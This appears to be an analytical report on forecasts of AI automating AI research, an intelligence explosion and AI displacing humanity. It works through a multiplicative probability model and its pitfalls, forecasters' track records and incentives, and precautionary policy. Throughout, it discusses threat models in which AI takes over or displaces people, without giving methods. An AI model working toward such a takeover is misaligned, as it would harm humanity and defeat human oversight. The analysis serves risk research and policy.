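Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's success in mathematics. He doesn't give a probability for his forecast, but he thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers in as little as a couple of months, and he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks solving well-defined problems, which AI already does very well, is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies can use a training method that works even if nobody understands why, while mathematicians want their theorems to lead to new understanding.

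Clark and the expert panel are predicting different things, so their dates, which are more than twenty years apart, aren't directly comparable. The panel's AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did all of Anthropic's research in 2028 could still fail this test if it negotiated poorly or if Anthropic didn't sell it.

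The panel's date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. By the same calculation, their chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%.

Erdil's two figures are also compatible. A 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 leaves an 80% chance of slower progress, so his median date can easily be 2040. Patel's introduction to the debate doesn't define "full automation" either, and the term may include far more than AI research.

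Christiano's 10% and 50% estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. That fits his estimate of 50% over three years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the 50% without mentioning the three years, which makes it easy to misread. Dividing Christiano's 10% by his one in three doesn't give a valid 30% chance that a superintelligence would take over, because only the one in three assumes that nobody slows down.

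Other well-known forecasts are about different events. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. This is a claim about consequences, not timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) thinks a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050, but such an event needn't involve a takeoff.

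Some disagreement remains after allowing for all this. Christiano's one in three covers a single year, while Erdil's 20% covers about two. Erdil says they differ mainly on how likely an explosion from software alone is, which he puts at 10–20% over the next three years.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to find where two people disagree is to divide the path to displacement into steps and ask both people for the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody in the table above has endorsed them.

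| Step | Cautious | Worried | Cautious total if only this figure changes to the worried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2030 | 20% | 80% | 0.72% |
| Progress then keeps speeding up by itself | 30% | 70% | 0.42% |
| The gains spread to broad capabilities | 30% | 80% | 0.48% |
| AI then displaces humanity | 10% | 50% | 0.90% |
| **All four steps** | **0.18%** | **22.4%** | |

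The worried forecaster's total is more than 120 times the cautious forecaster's, although their figures never differ by more than a factor of five at any step. The last step, displacement, changes the total most because the probabilities are multiplied and the ratio between the two figures is largest there, at 50% to 10%. The gap on automation is wider in percentage points, but 80% is only four times 20%. If the worried forecaster adopted the cautious figure for displacement and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 22.4% to about 4.5%.

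In a small survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, people disagreed more about the consequences of fast AI progress than about whether it would happen. METR asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom it called experts, and ten superforecasters how likely it was that any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. This measure of progress includes bigger training budgets as well as better algorithms, so the event doesn't strictly require a self-improvement loop.

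METR also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when METR told them to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The sample was only 18 people, and none of these events is the same as humanity being displaced. Even so, the survey suggests that people who agree about a takeoff could still disagree enormously about how dangerous it would be.

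### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The steps aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to find learning new skills easy or hard. If it is easy, self-sustaining acceleration and spread to broad capabilities each have a 90% chance, and if it is hard, they each have a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of both. But both happen 81% of the time if learning is easy and 1% of the time if it is hard, so the correct answer is 41%.

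To avoid this error, forecasters have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who expects a chip shortage to prevent acceleration should suppose that progress accelerated anyway, ask what they must have been wrong about, and estimate the probability of the next step with that in mind.

Splitting the path into more steps can also make the estimated probability misleadingly small. Four steps at 80% each give 41%, while ten give 11%. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding plausible conditions, especially if some of the new conditions are nearly certain once the earlier ones are met.

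The calculation also covers only one route to displacement. Progress could start to accelerate while people still do part of the research, or people could hand over control gradually without any explosion. If these other routes have a 3% chance of leading to displacement when the four-step route doesn't, the cautious total rises from 0.18% to about 3.2%, and almost all of that risk comes from routes the calculation left out. The worried total rises only from about 22% to 25%. The cautious forecaster therefore has more reason than the worried one to share Smith's doubt that safety discussions should focus on an explosion.

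None of these estimates isolates the effect of bundling capabilities. To do that, a forecaster would have to give one probability of displacement if companies automate research with general agents and another if they use separate tools. In the example, bundling would mostly affect the last two steps. If keeping abilities separate halved the probability of both, it would cut the total probability to a quarter of its original value, but nobody has measured the effect.

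In the interview study, a startup founder came closest to this with a remark about "spikiness", the tendency of models to be excellent at some things and poor at others. The founder thought rapid acceleration would become more likely as models became less spiky, because a model could then improve itself in every way it needed to. This is a reason to think breadth could strengthen the self-improvement loop itself, but it is one person's opinion, and the founder gave no number.

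### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the spring 2026 survey, the expert panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

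In the first results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was wrong, but it came much sooner than the forecast suggested. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives an older example, in which experts surveyed in 2023 thought AI wouldn't manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it probably already could.

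Forecasts of AGI haven't always moved in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that only one of the forecasters it covers moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier should do so now, so the recent shift is not by itself a reason to expect another. It does suggest that these dates depend heavily on how impressive the latest models are.

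Several forecasts also rely on METR's results. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, used METR's measurements of task length to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Clark uses the same measurements, and Patel and Christiano both cite METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If METR's results are misleading, they could all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

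Past underestimates mostly concern what AI can do, so they are a good reason to raise the probability of automated research but much weaker evidence about whether AI would then displace humanity. In the example, raising the chance of automation from 20% to 80% still leaves the cautious total below 1%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that last step, because nothing like it has happened. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, and it is unclear how much that skill helps with an unprecedented event.

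### What forecasters stand to gain

AI companies benefit when investors believe their products will soon do the work of experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims about AI with "at least one eye on marketing". Sceptics in the interview study said the same of the leading companies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, so he has a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be able to do AI research.

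Predicting a takeover doesn't serve that interest, because it could bring strict regulation. Christiano's forecast is even harder to explain as marketing. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

Academics have incentives too. One professor interviewed described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Campaigners need people to take the danger seriously, and writers on every side attract readers with bold claims. Since almost everyone has some reason to exaggerate or play down the risk, motives are a poor way to choose between forecasts. They are more useful for deciding which claims need checking, especially when only a company has the data.

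### Why new evidence may not settle it

Better data would help less than one might hope, according to CSET, whose January 2026 report describes a workshop held the previous July. Its participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation works. CSET describes four:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the resulting acceleration quickly removes whatever bottlenecks remain.
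- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI never learns to do some parts of the research, and those parts limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

People on each side can explain evidence that seems to count against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software and predicted that models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the self-improvement loop getting stronger. Those who expect slow progress can reply that these were the tasks easiest to specify and check, so AI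 is just reaching the next obstacle sooner.

The most informative evidence might also come late. CSET ranks research skills from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy at the top. AI might show little ability at the top level until shortly before it can do everything. CSET suggests tracking how long AI takes to move from each level to the next, which could give some earlier warning.

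Surprises are harder to explain away when people have said in advance what would change their minds. Field and colleagues asked their participants to do this. A professor in China chose a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Anthropic's agents have arguably passed that milestone with their computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A researcher at a large technology company said that an intelligence explosion would look closer if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. The November rerun of *TASTE*, the test of choosing between research proposals, showed no such improvement, so the two results point in different directions.

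METR's survey offers a little more hope than the workshop that evidence could bring superforecasters and experts together on acceleration, even if they still disagreed about what would follow. When METR told participants to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' probability of much faster progress rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%.

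### Acting on a small probability

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between 20% and more than 50% isn't huge, and that either figure is high enough that the world needs a serious plan. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start immediately.

Even the example's cautious total of 0.18% could justify a good deal of preparation. Suppose that displacement meant extinction, and that requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would reduce the risk by a tenth. That is a reduction of 0.018 percentage points, or about one chance in 5,600. With eight billion people alive, it would save an average of about 1.4 million lives. Reporting would be worth the expense even if it were much less effective.

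A permanent loss also weakens the case for waiting. Governments usually do well to wait for better evidence, because they can correct a mistake later. They couldn't correct this one, and the evidence might arrive too late to use. Unnecessary reporting rules, by contrast, would waste some money until somebody repealed them.

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any policy, including two opposite ones. A pause in development, for example, might prevent a disaster, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead. When a policy could either raise or lower the risk, high stakes make it more important to find out which, but they don't make the policy a good one. Christiano's proposal tries to deal with this problem by having companies fix their security before they slow down. He fears that otherwise an adversary could steal their models or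 methods and race ahead during the slowdown.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on the harm it could do. A long pause could delay new medicines, and if progress would have been gradual anyway, the delay would add little safety. Erdil, who gives an explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, wants a plan but thinks it is too early to pause.
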